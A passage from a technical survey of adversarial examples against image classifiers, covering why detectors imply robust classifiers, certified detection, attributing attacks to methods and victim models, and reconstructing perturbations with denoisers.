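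d(x, w) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector either rejects or correctly classifies each input within ε of x. It accepted w, which is within ε of x, so it classified w correctly. The new classifier can therefore fail only on inputs where the detector fails.

Suppose inputs are single numbers, with an ordinary input of class A at 2 and one of class B at 8. The detector outputs A from 1 to 3 and B from 7 to 9, and it rejects everything else. An attacker with a budget of 4 can move the 2 anywhere from −2 to 6, where the detector outputs only A or "reject", and can move the 8 anywhere from 4 to 12, where it outputs only B or "reject". The detector is therefore robust at ε = 4, and the theorem implies that a classifier robust at ε = 2 exists.

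If the attacker moves the 2 to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 2 to 6, finds accepted values only between 2 and 3, and correctly returns A. If the attacker moves the 2 to 5.5, a change of 3.5, the detector still rejects it. But the search now runs from 3.5 to 7.5, where the detector labels all the accepted values B, so the classifier is wrong. The detector can reject 5.5 without determining whether it was a 2 that someone raised or an 8 that someone lowered, but the classifier has to choose.

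Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. A code that sends 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes" can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one. A receiver who gets 011 knows that something went wrong. If at most one digit can have flipped, the message must have been "yes", but if two can have flipped, it might have been either.

The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so even a search that tried only the largest change up or down for each value would have to check 2^3072 images.

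### From a classifier to a slow detector

Conversely, one can build a detector that is robust at ε from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector runs the classifier on x′ and searches all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x′. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label for x′.

If the attacker moves x by at most ε to x′ and this detector accepts x′ with a wrong class, the classifier must give that wrong class to everything within ε/2 of x′. The midpoint between x and x′ lies within ε/2 of both, so the classifier gets the midpoint wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it is robust within ε/2 of x. In the example with numbers, a classifier that switches from A to B at 5 is robust to changes of up to 2 for both ordinary inputs. The detector built from it rejects everything from 3 to 7, so an attacker would have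 to move the input 2 by more than 5 to get the answer B.

Tramèr states this result for any distance, but the proof needs a midpoint between x and x′, which always exists under L2 and L-infinity but may not under L0. For example, if x and x′ differ in three pixels and ε is 3, no image is within 1.5 pixels of both.

The detector also rejects an ordinary input if the classifier gives a different answer for some nearby input, so the detector's accuracy on ordinary inputs is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

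Together, the two results mean that some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. For instance, Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high enough ordinary accuracy must have at least a certain robust risk at ε. A detector with the same ordinary accuracy must have at least that risk at 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives the detector's distance as ε/2, but his theorem supports 2ε.) Proofs that a robust classifier would take too long to compute do not extend to detectors, because the classifier in the theorem is itself slow to compute.

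### Fourteen detectors compared with the best classifiers

Reviewers can use the theorem to check a detector's claimed robust accuracy at ε by comparing it with the best classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. Researchers have tested robust classifiers for years with strong standard attacks, so the best classifier results are fairly reliable.

Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. For example, the reported rates for Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector imply a robust accuracy of at least 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9. That would imply that a slow classifier exists with the same robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best classifier Tramèr could find had 30%. The table shows this detector and six others.

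| Detector | Images | ε | Implied accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
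| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a better classifier than any then known. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most of them but not all. One ImageNet detector implied a classifier with 7% robust accuracy, when the best known classifier had 5%.

A supporter of these detectors could reply that a classifier with unlimited computing time should beat practical ones, but Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so they seem to be limited by data rather than computation. The construction needs no data beyond what the detector used, and it uses its extra computing time only when classifying an input, not in training. This evidence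 is not proof, and Tramèr leaves the question open.

Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks. Miller's 75% may be accurate for those attacks. The comparison makes it implausible only as a claim about every attack within the budget. Raghuram and colleagues did use adaptive attacks, but on MNIST they allowed an L2 distance of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace a 3 with an 8. Their detector's apparent robust accuracy of at least 74% at this distance must therefore be due to a weak attack.

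Passing the check doesn't show that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' noise test was one of only two detectors whose results looked plausible, and a later attack evaded it completely.

### Comparison with current records

Tramèr's comparison used classifiers from 2021 or earlier. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the best CIFAR-10 entry as of April 2026 has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, up from 66.10% for the best comparable model from 2021. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% at the same budget and 86.06% at an L2 distance of 0.5, both in the paper's own tests.

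These records are for other distances, so they settle only some of the comparisons. A classifier's robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. Lee and colleagues' results imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, so it would have at least 81% at 8/255 and still beat the current record by six points or more. A detector by Li and colleagues implies 80% at 13/255, which is even harder to believe. One by Yin and colleagues implies 90% at an L2 distance of 0.85, when the best result even at 0.5 is about 86%.

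For Miller's detector, no current result is available at an L2 distance of 1.45. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 0.5 as the only L2 distance that RobustBench covers for CIFAR-10. The 30% is therefore probably out of date, but a gain of nearly eight points, like the one at 8/255, would leave it far below 75%.

The same check applies to newer detectors. For RADAR, the detector trained on adaptive attacks, at most 6% of attacks succeeded at a false positive rate of 5% and a main budget of 16/255. If its CIFAR-10 classifier has an ordinary error of 5%, the bound gives a robust accuracy of at least 84% at 16/255, which implies a slow classifier with at least 84% robust accuracy at 8/255. That exceeds the current record, and would fall to it only if the ordinary error were about 14%. Either RADAR implies a major, unreported advance in robust classification, or a stronger attack would succeed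 much more often.

### Certified detection

These robust accuracies depend on how strong the attacks were. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within the budget can cause an undetected error, so no future attack can lower its result.

Interval bound propagation is a simple way to obtain such a proof. It computes, one layer at a time, the lowest and highest value each unit of the network could take for any input within the budget. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its value lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the last layer's ranges show that the correct class always has the highest logit, the classifier is provably correct on that image and on every altered version within the budget.

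The ranges can be too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the method puts a − a between −0.2 and 0.2, although the difference is always 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and as a result many images fail the test even though no attack on them exists.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues extended certification to detection in 2021 by adding an "abstain" class to the classifier. An image of class y is safe against a wrong class k if, for every allowed change, the logit for y or the logit for "abstain" is at least as high as the logit for k. For example, an attacker might be able to raise B's logit above A's on a photograph of A, but the system will never output B if the "abstain" logit stays above B's for every allowed change.

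Their detector had a certified accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. At half that budget, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered, by Zhang and colleagues, had 39%. With both budgets doubled, the detector had 32% and the classifier 33%. Weak attacks can't have inflated these results, and they agree closely with the theorem, since the option to abstain let the detector roughly match the classifier at twice the budget. Tramèr gives less weight to this comparison because unlimited computing time clearly helps with certification. One could in principle check every image within the budget.

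*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) uses several abstain classes. An extra network layer could merge them into one, but it would widen the interval bounds. In a small example with 400 points, these bounds failed on 13 points for a two-layer network with two abstain classes, and on 21 for a three-layer network with one. Adding classes alone didn't help in training, because the network assigned all the adversarial examples to a few of them. After the researchers changed the training to spread the examples out, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was more than 5% higher than with one abstain class.

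These models still have low certified accuracy and low ordinary accuracy. RobustBench lists a version of Zhang and colleagues' classifier with a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. It classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly, which is too low an accuracy for a bank.

### Limits of the theorem

Tramèr concludes that the option to reject inputs helps robustness little, if at all. But a factor of two in the perturbation budget can still be useful. The best CIFAR-10 classifier he cites had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255, which implies a slow detector with 79% at 8/255, where the best comparable classifier from 2021 had about 66%. However, the detector would reject or misclassify about 21% of ordinary inputs, or some 210,000 of the bank's million photographs.

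The theorem applies only to distances that obey the triangle inequality, which excludes adversarial patches such as printed stickers. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. If an attacker puts one small patch in the top left corner of an image and another in the bottom right, each change is small. But no small patch covers both corners, so the total change can be much larger than the sum of the two. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for patches.

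Robust risk also assumes that the attacker finds the worst input within the budget. Many real attackers won't, so a detector that stops only known attacks may still be worth having. The theorem also covers only systems that evaluate one input at a time. It doesn't cover batch tests or systems that compare a customer's successive queries, which have more information to use.

### What an evaluation should report

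A credible evaluation has to give the true positive rate at stated low false positive rates, or the full ROC curve, not just the AUC. It should also say how many ordinary images the false positive rate is based on, and what fraction of flagged images would be adversarial if attacks made up a realistic share of the inputs.

Tramèr asks researchers to report robust risk with detection at a stated distance and budget, so that readers can compare it with robust classifiers at half the budget. Readers also need the same classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs when it has no defence. Bunzel found that papers on robust classifiers rarely give this baseline. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the accuracy of 96 robust models on ordinary inputs averaged 7.6 points below that of undefended models of the same or a similar design. Rejecting 5% of ordinary images is a comparable loss, although users can try again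 after a rejection and may not notice a misclassification.

A paper should describe the attack in as much detail as the detector. Carlini and Wagner require a test against an attacker who knows how the defence works, and no standard attack can serve as that test for every design. The maintainers of RobustBench write that adaptive evaluations can't be standardised, and that their fixed set of attacks is accurate only for restricted kinds of model. Even on their leaderboard, one classifier's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when they added adversarial images computed on a related model. A paper should therefore report the attacker's loss, the weights tried, the step size and the number of steps, and count the defence as failing on an image if any of the attacks succeeds.

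Researchers can also check the attack itself by raising its perturbation budget until it is large enough to turn one image into another of a different class. If the detector still seems to work at that budget, as Raghuram's did on MNIST, the attack is too weak for its results at smaller budgets to mean much. Releasing the trained classifier and detector lets other researchers try attacks that the designers didn't think of.

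## Identifying the attack method and the model it was computed on

Some researchers use the marks that attacks leave to work out which attack produced an image. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a research programme on this, called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED). According to its web page, DARPA's *RED*, the programme aims to recover the "toolchains" behind attacks automatically, because this "may aid in identifying an adversary". For the altered photograph in the bank example, the toolchain would include the attack method, its settings and the model whose gradients the impostor followed. RED also covers falsified images, video, audio and text, and aims to build databases of known toolchains.

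DARPA's page gives no start or end date for the programme, but researchers were citing its announcement by 2021. The U.S. Department of Defense's *RED* (2022), a notice dated 9 May 2022, lists Bruce Draper as project lead. The name is now also used more widely, as in a monograph by Yao, Guo and colleagues that applies it to work on adversarial perturbations, the models under attack and the generators behind synthetic images.

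### Attack attribution as classification

Most work on attack attribution treats it as ordinary classification. Researchers run several known attacks, label each adversarial example with the attack and perhaps its settings, and train a network to predict the label. The network always outputs one of its training labels, unless its designers add an "unknown" output. With 13 equally common labels, random guessing is right 7.7% of the time.

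Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, used 13 labels on ImageNet photographs, one for unaltered images and 12 for the combinations of six attacks and two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Two of the attacks were versions of the fast gradient sign method, with a step of 1 or 3 brightness levels out of 255. The other four were versions of PGD, with the same step sizes and either 8 or 16 steps.

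Two filters borrowed from image forensics make the marks an attack leaves easier to see. One of them, the Laplacian filter, adds up a pixel's eight neighbours and subtracts eight times the pixel itself. In a flat area where every pixel is 100, the result is 0. If an attack raises one pixel to 103, the result at that pixel is 800 − 824 = −24. The filter therefore removes most of the picture and magnifies small irregularities.

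The second filter, a co-occurrence matrix, is a 256-by-256 table that counts how often a pixel of value i has a neighbour of value j. In the flat area, every pair falls in the cell (100, 100). If an attack moves each pixel up or down by 1, the pairs spread over four cells: (99, 99), (99, 101), (101, 99) and (101, 101). Goebel and colleagues made separate tables for horizontal and vertical neighbours in each of the three colours.

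To answer a broader question, such as which model the attack was computed on, they added up the probabilities of the labels for each possible answer. If the six ResNet50 labels total 0.7, the six VGG16 labels 0.2 and the unaltered label 0.1, the answer is ResNet50. The table shows accuracy averaged over the classes.

| Question | Chance | Unfiltered image | Laplacian | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
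| Altered or not? | 50% | 92.1% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Unaltered, fast gradient sign or PGD? | 33% | 91.9% | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| Unaltered, ResNet50 or VGG16? | 33% | 92.5% | 83.4% | 86.5% |
| Which of the 13 labels? | 7.7% | 92.8% | 76.6% | 83.5% |

The filters helped identify the attack method but made the network harder to identify. With co-occurrence matrices, the system misclassified 75% of the weakest attacks on VGG16 as the same attack on ResNet50. Pixel statistics apparently preserve the pattern of the attack's steps but lose much of what the network's gradients contributed.

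Goebel and colleagues also estimated settings by averaging the known values, weighted by their probabilities. If step size 1 has a probability of 0.6 and step size 3 has 0.2, the estimate is (1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 1.5. The test included settings missing from training, such as PGD with 12 steps. For step sizes, the estimates were better than always giving the middle value. For the number of steps, which was 8, 12 or 16, the root mean square error was between 3.42 and 4.17. Always answering 12 would have given an error of 3.27, so the system learned nothing useful about this setting.

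### The image or the perturbation

The evidence that identifies an attack is in the perturbation, which is faint compared with the picture. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, measured how much the picture interferes with identifying the attack. They attacked one undefended ResNet50 with the fast gradient sign method, two versions of PGD (L-infinity and L2) and Square, a black-box attack that searches at random. They used four perturbation budgets for each attack and gave each combination of attack and budget its own label, for a total of 16. A universal patch, a printed-looking square that works on many images, was the 17th label. The photographs came from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

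They trained the same kind of network on the attacked images, on the true perturbations, and on rough estimates of the perturbations. They estimated each perturbation by compressing the attacked image as a JPEG and subtracting the compressed version from the attacked image.

In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison with six labels: PGD, DeepFool, the L2 and L-infinity versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, a patch, and unaltered images. They used a trained network to estimate the perturbation, and gave the attributor both the estimate and the attacked image. The first two rows of the table are from Nicholson and Emanuele, and the last two are from Souri and colleagues.

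| Images | Labels | Chance | Attacked image only | With estimated perturbation | With true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 17 | 5.9% | 54.8% | 85.1% | 99.4% |
| Imagenette, more budgets | 21 | 4.8% | not reported | 72.1% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 16.7% | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 6 | 16.7% | 59.4% | 85.5% | 95.7% |

The column for the estimated perturbation is the relevant one for an investigator who doesn't have the original photograph. The 54.8% is an average over four training runs with a standard deviation of 15.6 points, so unstable training may partly explain why it is low. Goebel and colleagues did get 92.8% from unfiltered images, though with fewer and more closely related attacks.

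Nicholson and Emanuele's attributor made most of its mistakes on small budgets. When they added four more L2 budgets between 0.1 and 0.4, accuracy with the JPEG estimate fell by 13 points, mostly because the network confused these budgets with each other. The difference between these budgets might not matter to an investigator, but the confusion shows that the estimate preserves more information about the kind of attack than about its exact strength.

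They also checked whether the network could be identifying attacks by the wrong classes they produced. It probably wasn't, since PGD and Square most often produced the same wrong class for pictures of a tench, a kind of fish. The classifier's class boundaries seem to determine which wrong class an untargeted attack produces, which is another reason not to assume the attacker chose it.

On CIFAR-10, Souri and colleagues' attributor recognised only 12% of unaltered images as unaltered from the image alone, and classified the rest as attacks. With the estimated perturbation, it recognised all the unaltered images. Overall, it did as well with the estimated perturbation as with the true one, and slightly better on the L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack (74.1% against 71.6%). The estimate can outperform the true perturbation because they trained the estimating network partly to make attribution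 easier, so its output can exaggerate the differences between attacks.

The attacks that make the smallest, most image-specific changes are the hardest to tell apart. On Tiny-ImageNet, Souri and colleagues' system identified 99.9% of PGD images but only 57.7% of L-infinity Carlini-Wagner images. *PRAT* (2023), a study of attack identification across several target networks, also reports that DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the similar NewtonFool attack are often mistaken for each other.

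### Recovering the distance constraint

All of these attributors are networks that come with no explanation of when they should work. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, looked for conditions under which an investigator can provably recover the distance measure that limited the attack. They considered L2, L-infinity and L1, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

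The three limits lead to differently shaped perturbations. Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient of the loss is (3, −4) and each limit is 1. To raise the loss as fast as possible, an L1 attacker changes only the more sensitive pixel, so the perturbation is (0, −1). An L2 attacker follows the gradient and changes the image by (0.6, −0.8). An L-infinity attacker changes both pixels as much as allowed, by (1, −1).

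Thaker and colleagues try to write the attacked image x′ as a mixture of training images plus a mixture of known perturbations:

x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a

The columns of D_s are training images, sorted into one block per class. The columns of D_a are perturbations computed on training images, sorted into one block for each pair of class and distance. The lists c_s and c_a say how much of each column to use. Many mixtures give the same x′, so the method looks for one that uses few blocks, by minimising

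Σ ‖c_s[i]‖ + Σ ‖c_a[i][j]‖

where i is the class, j is the distance and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of the coefficients in a block. Coefficients of 3 and 4 in the same block cost √(3² + 4²) = 5, while the same coefficients in two different blocks cost 3 + 4 = 7. If the cheapest mixture consists of photographs of A and L-infinity perturbations of A, the investigator concludes that someone altered a photograph of A under an L-infinity limit.

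This assumes that known perturbations can be combined into a new one. Thaker and colleagues justify the assumption for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of images into regions and is linear within each. Gradients at a new image are therefore combinations of gradients at training images in the same region, if the region contains any.

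The theorem gives a sufficient condition for recovering both the class and the distance. Roughly, the columns of the correct blocks must point in enough directions to cover the space they span, and all other columns must point far enough away from that space. The condition depends only on the two collections D_s and D_a, so in principle a defender could check it before any attack.

On real images, the method did much worse than one might expect from the theorem. The table shows how often it identified the correct distance out of three, where chance is 33%. The last column is for a later version.

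| Images | Mixture of training images (2022) | Generative model (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| YaleB faces | 55.7% | not tested |
| MNIST digits | 51.9% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 33.3% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 37.7% | 56% |

YaleB contains faces of 38 people under varying light, and Thaker and colleagues chose it because it fits their assumptions well. On YaleB, the method identified the person in 96% of attacked images but identified L1 attacks only 39% of the time. Either many of these images do not meet the condition for the guarantee, or the guarantee does not hold for the faster approximate calculation used in the experiments.

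They also tried three attack algorithms whose perturbations were not in D_a and reported a higher average on MNIST, 65.7%. But all three used L2 or L-infinity limits, and L1 had been the hardest case. The result shows that the method can recognise a familiar distance measure when the algorithm is new, but it doesn't show whether the method can handle a new kind of attack.

A mixture of training images describes a clean photograph poorly. *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) replaces this mixture with an image generator G, so that x′ ≈ G(z) + D_a c_a. The algorithm alternates between adjusting z, the generator's input, and adjusting the mixture of perturbations, D_a c_a. This improved results on all three datasets, although the CIFAR-10 figure comes from only 100 test examples.

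The new version instead guarantees that the search quickly reaches the best decomposition if the gradient stays large enough wherever the search is still far from the answer. Thaker and colleagues verified this condition on small artificial generators and conjecture that it holds in practice. Even then, the best decomposition may indicate the wrong distance. They suspect this happens on CIFAR-10 because the classifier is more complex than the networks for which they had justified combining known perturbations.

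### Model parsing

A perturbation also depends on the network whose gradients the attacker followed. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, try to infer four properties of that network, which they call the victim model:

- its architecture, one of five standard designs
- its kernel size, the width in pixels of the small window its filters use (3, 5 or 7)
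- its activation function, the formula applied to each unit's value (ReLU, tanh or ELU)
- its weight sparsity, the share of weights set to zero to make the network smaller (0%, 37.5% or 62.5%)

The researchers trained a network for each of the 135 combinations (5 × 3 × 3 × 3), attacked each one, and trained a small parsing network with one output for each property. A second network can first estimate the perturbation. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for L-infinity PGD with a budget of 8/255 and for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

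| Property | Chance | PGD, true | PGD, estimated | Carlini-Wagner, true | Carlini-Wagner, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20% | 96.1% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 64.1% |
| Kernel size | 33% | 97.6% | 88.2% | 98.1% | 69.8% |
| Activation function | 33% | 95.3% | 85.0% | 94.8% | 58.8% |
| Weight sparsity | 33% | 80.0% | 63.9% | 85.3% | 47.5% |
| All four | 0.7% | 73.1% | 46.1% | 79.3% | 19.4% |

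The Carlini-Wagner attack reveals slightly more than PGD when the true perturbation is known, but far less when the perturbation is estimated, presumably because its smaller changes are harder to separate from the image.

These tests used new images but the same victim models as training. The parsing network may therefore have learned to recognise those 135 particular networks rather than the effect of an attribute such as a kernel size of 5. In a separate test, accuracy dropped quickly when the architecture was not in the training data, which supports this explanation.

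Accuracy also fell on attacks that were missing from training, but changing a setting of a known attack lowered it only slightly. When the PGD step sizes in training and testing differed by a factor of 2.5, accuracy was 89% to 90%, compared with 95% or 96% when they matched. The parser generalized to new attacks in the same family but transferred poorly between families. Training on L-infinity PGD helped with other L-infinity gradient attacks, and training on one attack that estimates gradients from queries helped with another. Training on four attacks from different families improved results on every attack except Square.

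Square uses no gradients, so its perturbations contain little information about the network. Even when the true perturbation and the architecture were known, accuracy on the other three properties averaged 44%, against 33% by chance. The properties of victim models trained to resist adversarial examples were also hard to infer, which Yao and colleagues attribute to these models' weaker gradients.

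Model parsing can help show what the attacker knew. If an image that fooled the bank was computed on a network unlike the bank's, the attacker probably used a substitute. A match is weaker evidence, because the attacker may have had the bank's own model or another network of the same public design. The method is least reliable for networks between which attacks transfer most easily. Yao and colleagues found that networks differing only in weight sparsity were easy to attack with each other's adversarial examples and hard to tell apart by model parsing, because their gradients are similar.

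### Whether attribution could deter attackers

Nicholson and Emanuele suggest that attribution could deter attackers by making them fear being found out, but all of these systems identify software rather than people. Goebel and colleagues list four publicly downloadable toolkits that contain the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Suppose 200 people are equally likely to have attacked the bank, and 150 of them, including both the impostor and the security tester, would have used PGD. A correct and certain finding that the attack was PGD raises the probability that any given one of those 150 is the attacker from 0.50% to 0.67%.

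A private tool would be much better evidence of who the attacker is than a public one, because few people could have used it. But an attributor needs examples of a method to learn to recognize it, so it works best on public methods, which don't identify the attacker, and it may mistake a private tool for a public one.

Research on identifying which program generated a synthetic picture has the same problem. *Face-trace* (2026) warns that a classifier with fixed labels may assign pictures from unknown generators to known ones. To avoid this, *Proto-LeakNet* (2025) lets its system answer "unknown", which it distinguishes from identifying the new source. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026), a classifier trained on 17 generators could usually reject pictures from ten others because its confidence was low. It scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means naming every known generator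 correctly and rejecting every unknown one. It did worst on pictures from modified versions of known generators, which it attributed to the originals with high confidence.

If attack attribution behaves the same way, an attacker who modifies PGD will often look like one who uses the standard version. The figures may not carry over, since a generator produces the whole image and an attack adds only a faint perturbation.

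A careful attacker can also disguise the method, most easily by using a popular toolkit with its default settings. To hide the victim model, the attacker can run Square on a private copy. An attacker could also add the attributor's error to the attack's loss, as attackers do with detectors, and perhaps steer the attributor towards a label that implicates someone else. Nicholson and Emanuele acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attacks or attacks altered to make classification difficult. Until attribution holds up in such tests, it is unlikely to deter a careful attacker.

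Attribution may still be useful to defenders. Two attacks with the same rare settings could have a common source, and Goebel and colleagues suggest using recovered settings to retrain the classifier against the attack. Yao and colleagues tested changing the classifier's properties as a defence against PGD images computed on a substitute network. When the classifier had the same properties as the substitute, its accuracy on these images was zero. Switching to a different activation function raised accuracy to 50.1%, and also changing the kernel size and weight sparsity raised it to 66.3%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The defender can do this without knowing who the attacker is, but an attacker who notices the change can compute new images on a different substitute.

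## Reconstructing the change and explaining the error

Knowing that an attacker used PGD doesn't tell an investigator what changed in a particular photograph, or why the change misled the classifier. An investigator might want three separate results:

- A flag is a yes-or-no answer to whether the image is adversarial.
- A reconstruction is an estimate of the original image. Subtracting it from the altered image gives an estimate of the perturbation.
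- An explanation describes why the classifier gave the wrong answer. It is usually a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of the image that most supported the answer.

The flag, the reconstruction and the saliency map can each be right when another is wrong. Suppose the impostor at the bank alters a photograph of A to pass as B, and the changes around the eyes contribute most to the misidentification. The detector might correctly flag the photograph while the reconstruction is a smoothed face that the network still identifies as B. With a stricter threshold for flags, the detector might miss the same photograph even though a good reconstruction method recovers nearly every changed pixel. The flag and the reconstruction might both be right while the saliency map highlights the wall behind A. Even a saliency map that correctly highlights the eyes wouldn't show which pixels changed, because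 the network also relies on the eyes in unaltered photographs.

### Why removing noise is not enough

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, try to estimate the perturbation from the altered image alone. (This is not the Gong who trained a separate detector network in 2017.) They train a denoiser D, a network that takes an altered image x′ and outputs an estimate of the original:

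x̂ = D(x′), and δ̂ = x′ − x̂

Training the denoiser to minimise the average pixel difference between x̂ and the true original x is the obvious approach, but it can still leave the image misclassified. Suppose a classifier looks at two pixels and outputs B if 2p₁ + p₂ is above 1.55, and A otherwise. The original image (0.50, 0.50) gives 1.50, so the output is A. The attacker raises both pixels by 0.03, which gives 1.59 and changes the output to B. A denoiser that returns (0.52, 0.52) has moved closer to the original, but the sum is 1.56 and the output is still B. Another that returns (0.46, 0.56) is farther from the original than the attacked image was, yet it gives 1.48 and the correct output, A.

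Gong and colleagues therefore measure success at three levels:

- At the pixel level, they compute the average L2 distance between x̂ and x.
- At the prediction level, they count how often x̂ gets the same class as x, and how often x + δ̂ gets the same class as x′. The second figure shows whether the estimated perturbation would still cause the attacker's error. It needs the true original, so an investigator can't compute it in a real case.
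- At the saliency level, they measure how far the saliency maps of the estimated images overlap with those of the true ones.

A denoiser trained only to minimize pixel differences restored the original class for just 42.8% of ImageNet photographs. This training weights errors in all pixels equally, but a classifier may respond strongly to slight changes in certain combinations of pixels.

### Training the denoiser to preserve both classes

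Their solution, class-discriminative denoising, adds a known classifier f to the training. The denoiser minimises

mean |D(x′) − x| + λ · [ CE( f(x̂), f(x) ) + CE( f(x + δ̂), f(x′) ) ]

CE is the cross-entropy, which falls as two sets of class probabilities become more similar. The first CE term is lower when the classifier treats the estimated original like the true one, and the second is lower when the estimated perturbation causes the same error as the true one. The weight λ was 0.025.

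Gong and colleagues also trained on shifted crops of the images and on composites in which a rectangle from one image replaces part of another. These operations move the perturbation without distorting it, whereas blurring would damage the pattern the denoiser has to learn. The researchers applied the CE terms only where the transformed images kept their classes. These terms mattered more than the extra images. Without the CE terms, the denoiser restored the original class only 47.6% of the time.

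The training images came from the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, each run on five networks. The table compares three denoisers in this order: one trained only on pixels; one trained with denoised smoothing, an earlier method that also tries to preserve the original class but not the wrong class; and the class-discriminative denoiser. Gong and colleagues pooled the results for the three training attacks.

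| Attack | Pixel error | Original class restored | Wrong class reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three training attacks | 9.3 / 19.2 / 13.0 | 42.8 / 86.6 / 85.7% | 72.0 / 72.5 / 80.4% |
| AutoAttack | 6.4 / 16.6 / 8.8 | 84.7 / 92.6 / 94.6% | 85.5 / 83.3 / 88.4% |
| Feature Attack | 5.5 / 16.1 / 8.0 | 82.9 / 90.8 / 93.3% | 27.0 / 35.8 / 63.5% |
| Wasserstein attack | 9.8 / 17.4 / 11.7 | 92.5 / 96.2 / 97.5% | 35.0 / 37.1 / 37.5% |
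| PGD on a noise-smoothed classifier | 15.5 / 22.4 / 15.9 | 68.1 / 70.9 / 76.1% | 58.2 / 58.8 / 61.5% |
| PGD on CIFAR-10 | 0.9 / 4.5 / 1.5 | 9.9 / 71.8 / 71.8% | 92.6 / 89.7 / 99.6% |
| PGD aimed at the denoiser | 9.8 / 16.2 / 12.2 | 33.2 / 27.3 / 36.3% | 51.2 / 55.4 / 57.1% |

The pixel-only denoiser always had the smallest pixel error, but on CIFAR-10 it restored the original class for 9.9% of images, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

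The class-discriminative denoiser worked on several attacks it wasn't trained on, but it was often better at restoring the original class than at recovering the attack. The Wasserstein attack limits how far brightness moves across the image rather than how much each pixel changes. The denoiser restored the original class for 97.5% of these images, but its estimated perturbation reproduced the error for only 37.5%. The gap was smaller for Feature Attack, which imitates another image's internal values. As the last row of the table shows, an attacker who knew the denoiser and had a budget of 20/255 could keep the original class hidden in almost two-thirds of cases.

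An investigator could instead try to undo an attack by running PGD back towards the true class, if that class is known. Gong and colleagues tested this with the true class, the victim model and the perturbation budget given. Running PGD for 20 steps restored the class for 99.8% of images, but the resulting estimate of the perturbation reproduced the error for only 4.8%. It also moved the images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 20.6 to 27.5. On the same images, the class-discriminative denoiser restored the class for 83.2% and reproduced the error for 97.4%.

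Methods that only clean an image can tolerate such a mismatch. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) uses an estimated δ while reconstructing a clean image, and states that this estimate isn't the true perturbation. The estimate may be good enough for a bank that only wants the right name, but not for an investigator who wants to use δ as evidence.

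A defender may also run the denoiser on images flagged by mistake. On an equal mix of adversarial, noisy and clean images, class-discriminative denoising raised the classifier's accuracy from 63.1% to 89.1%.

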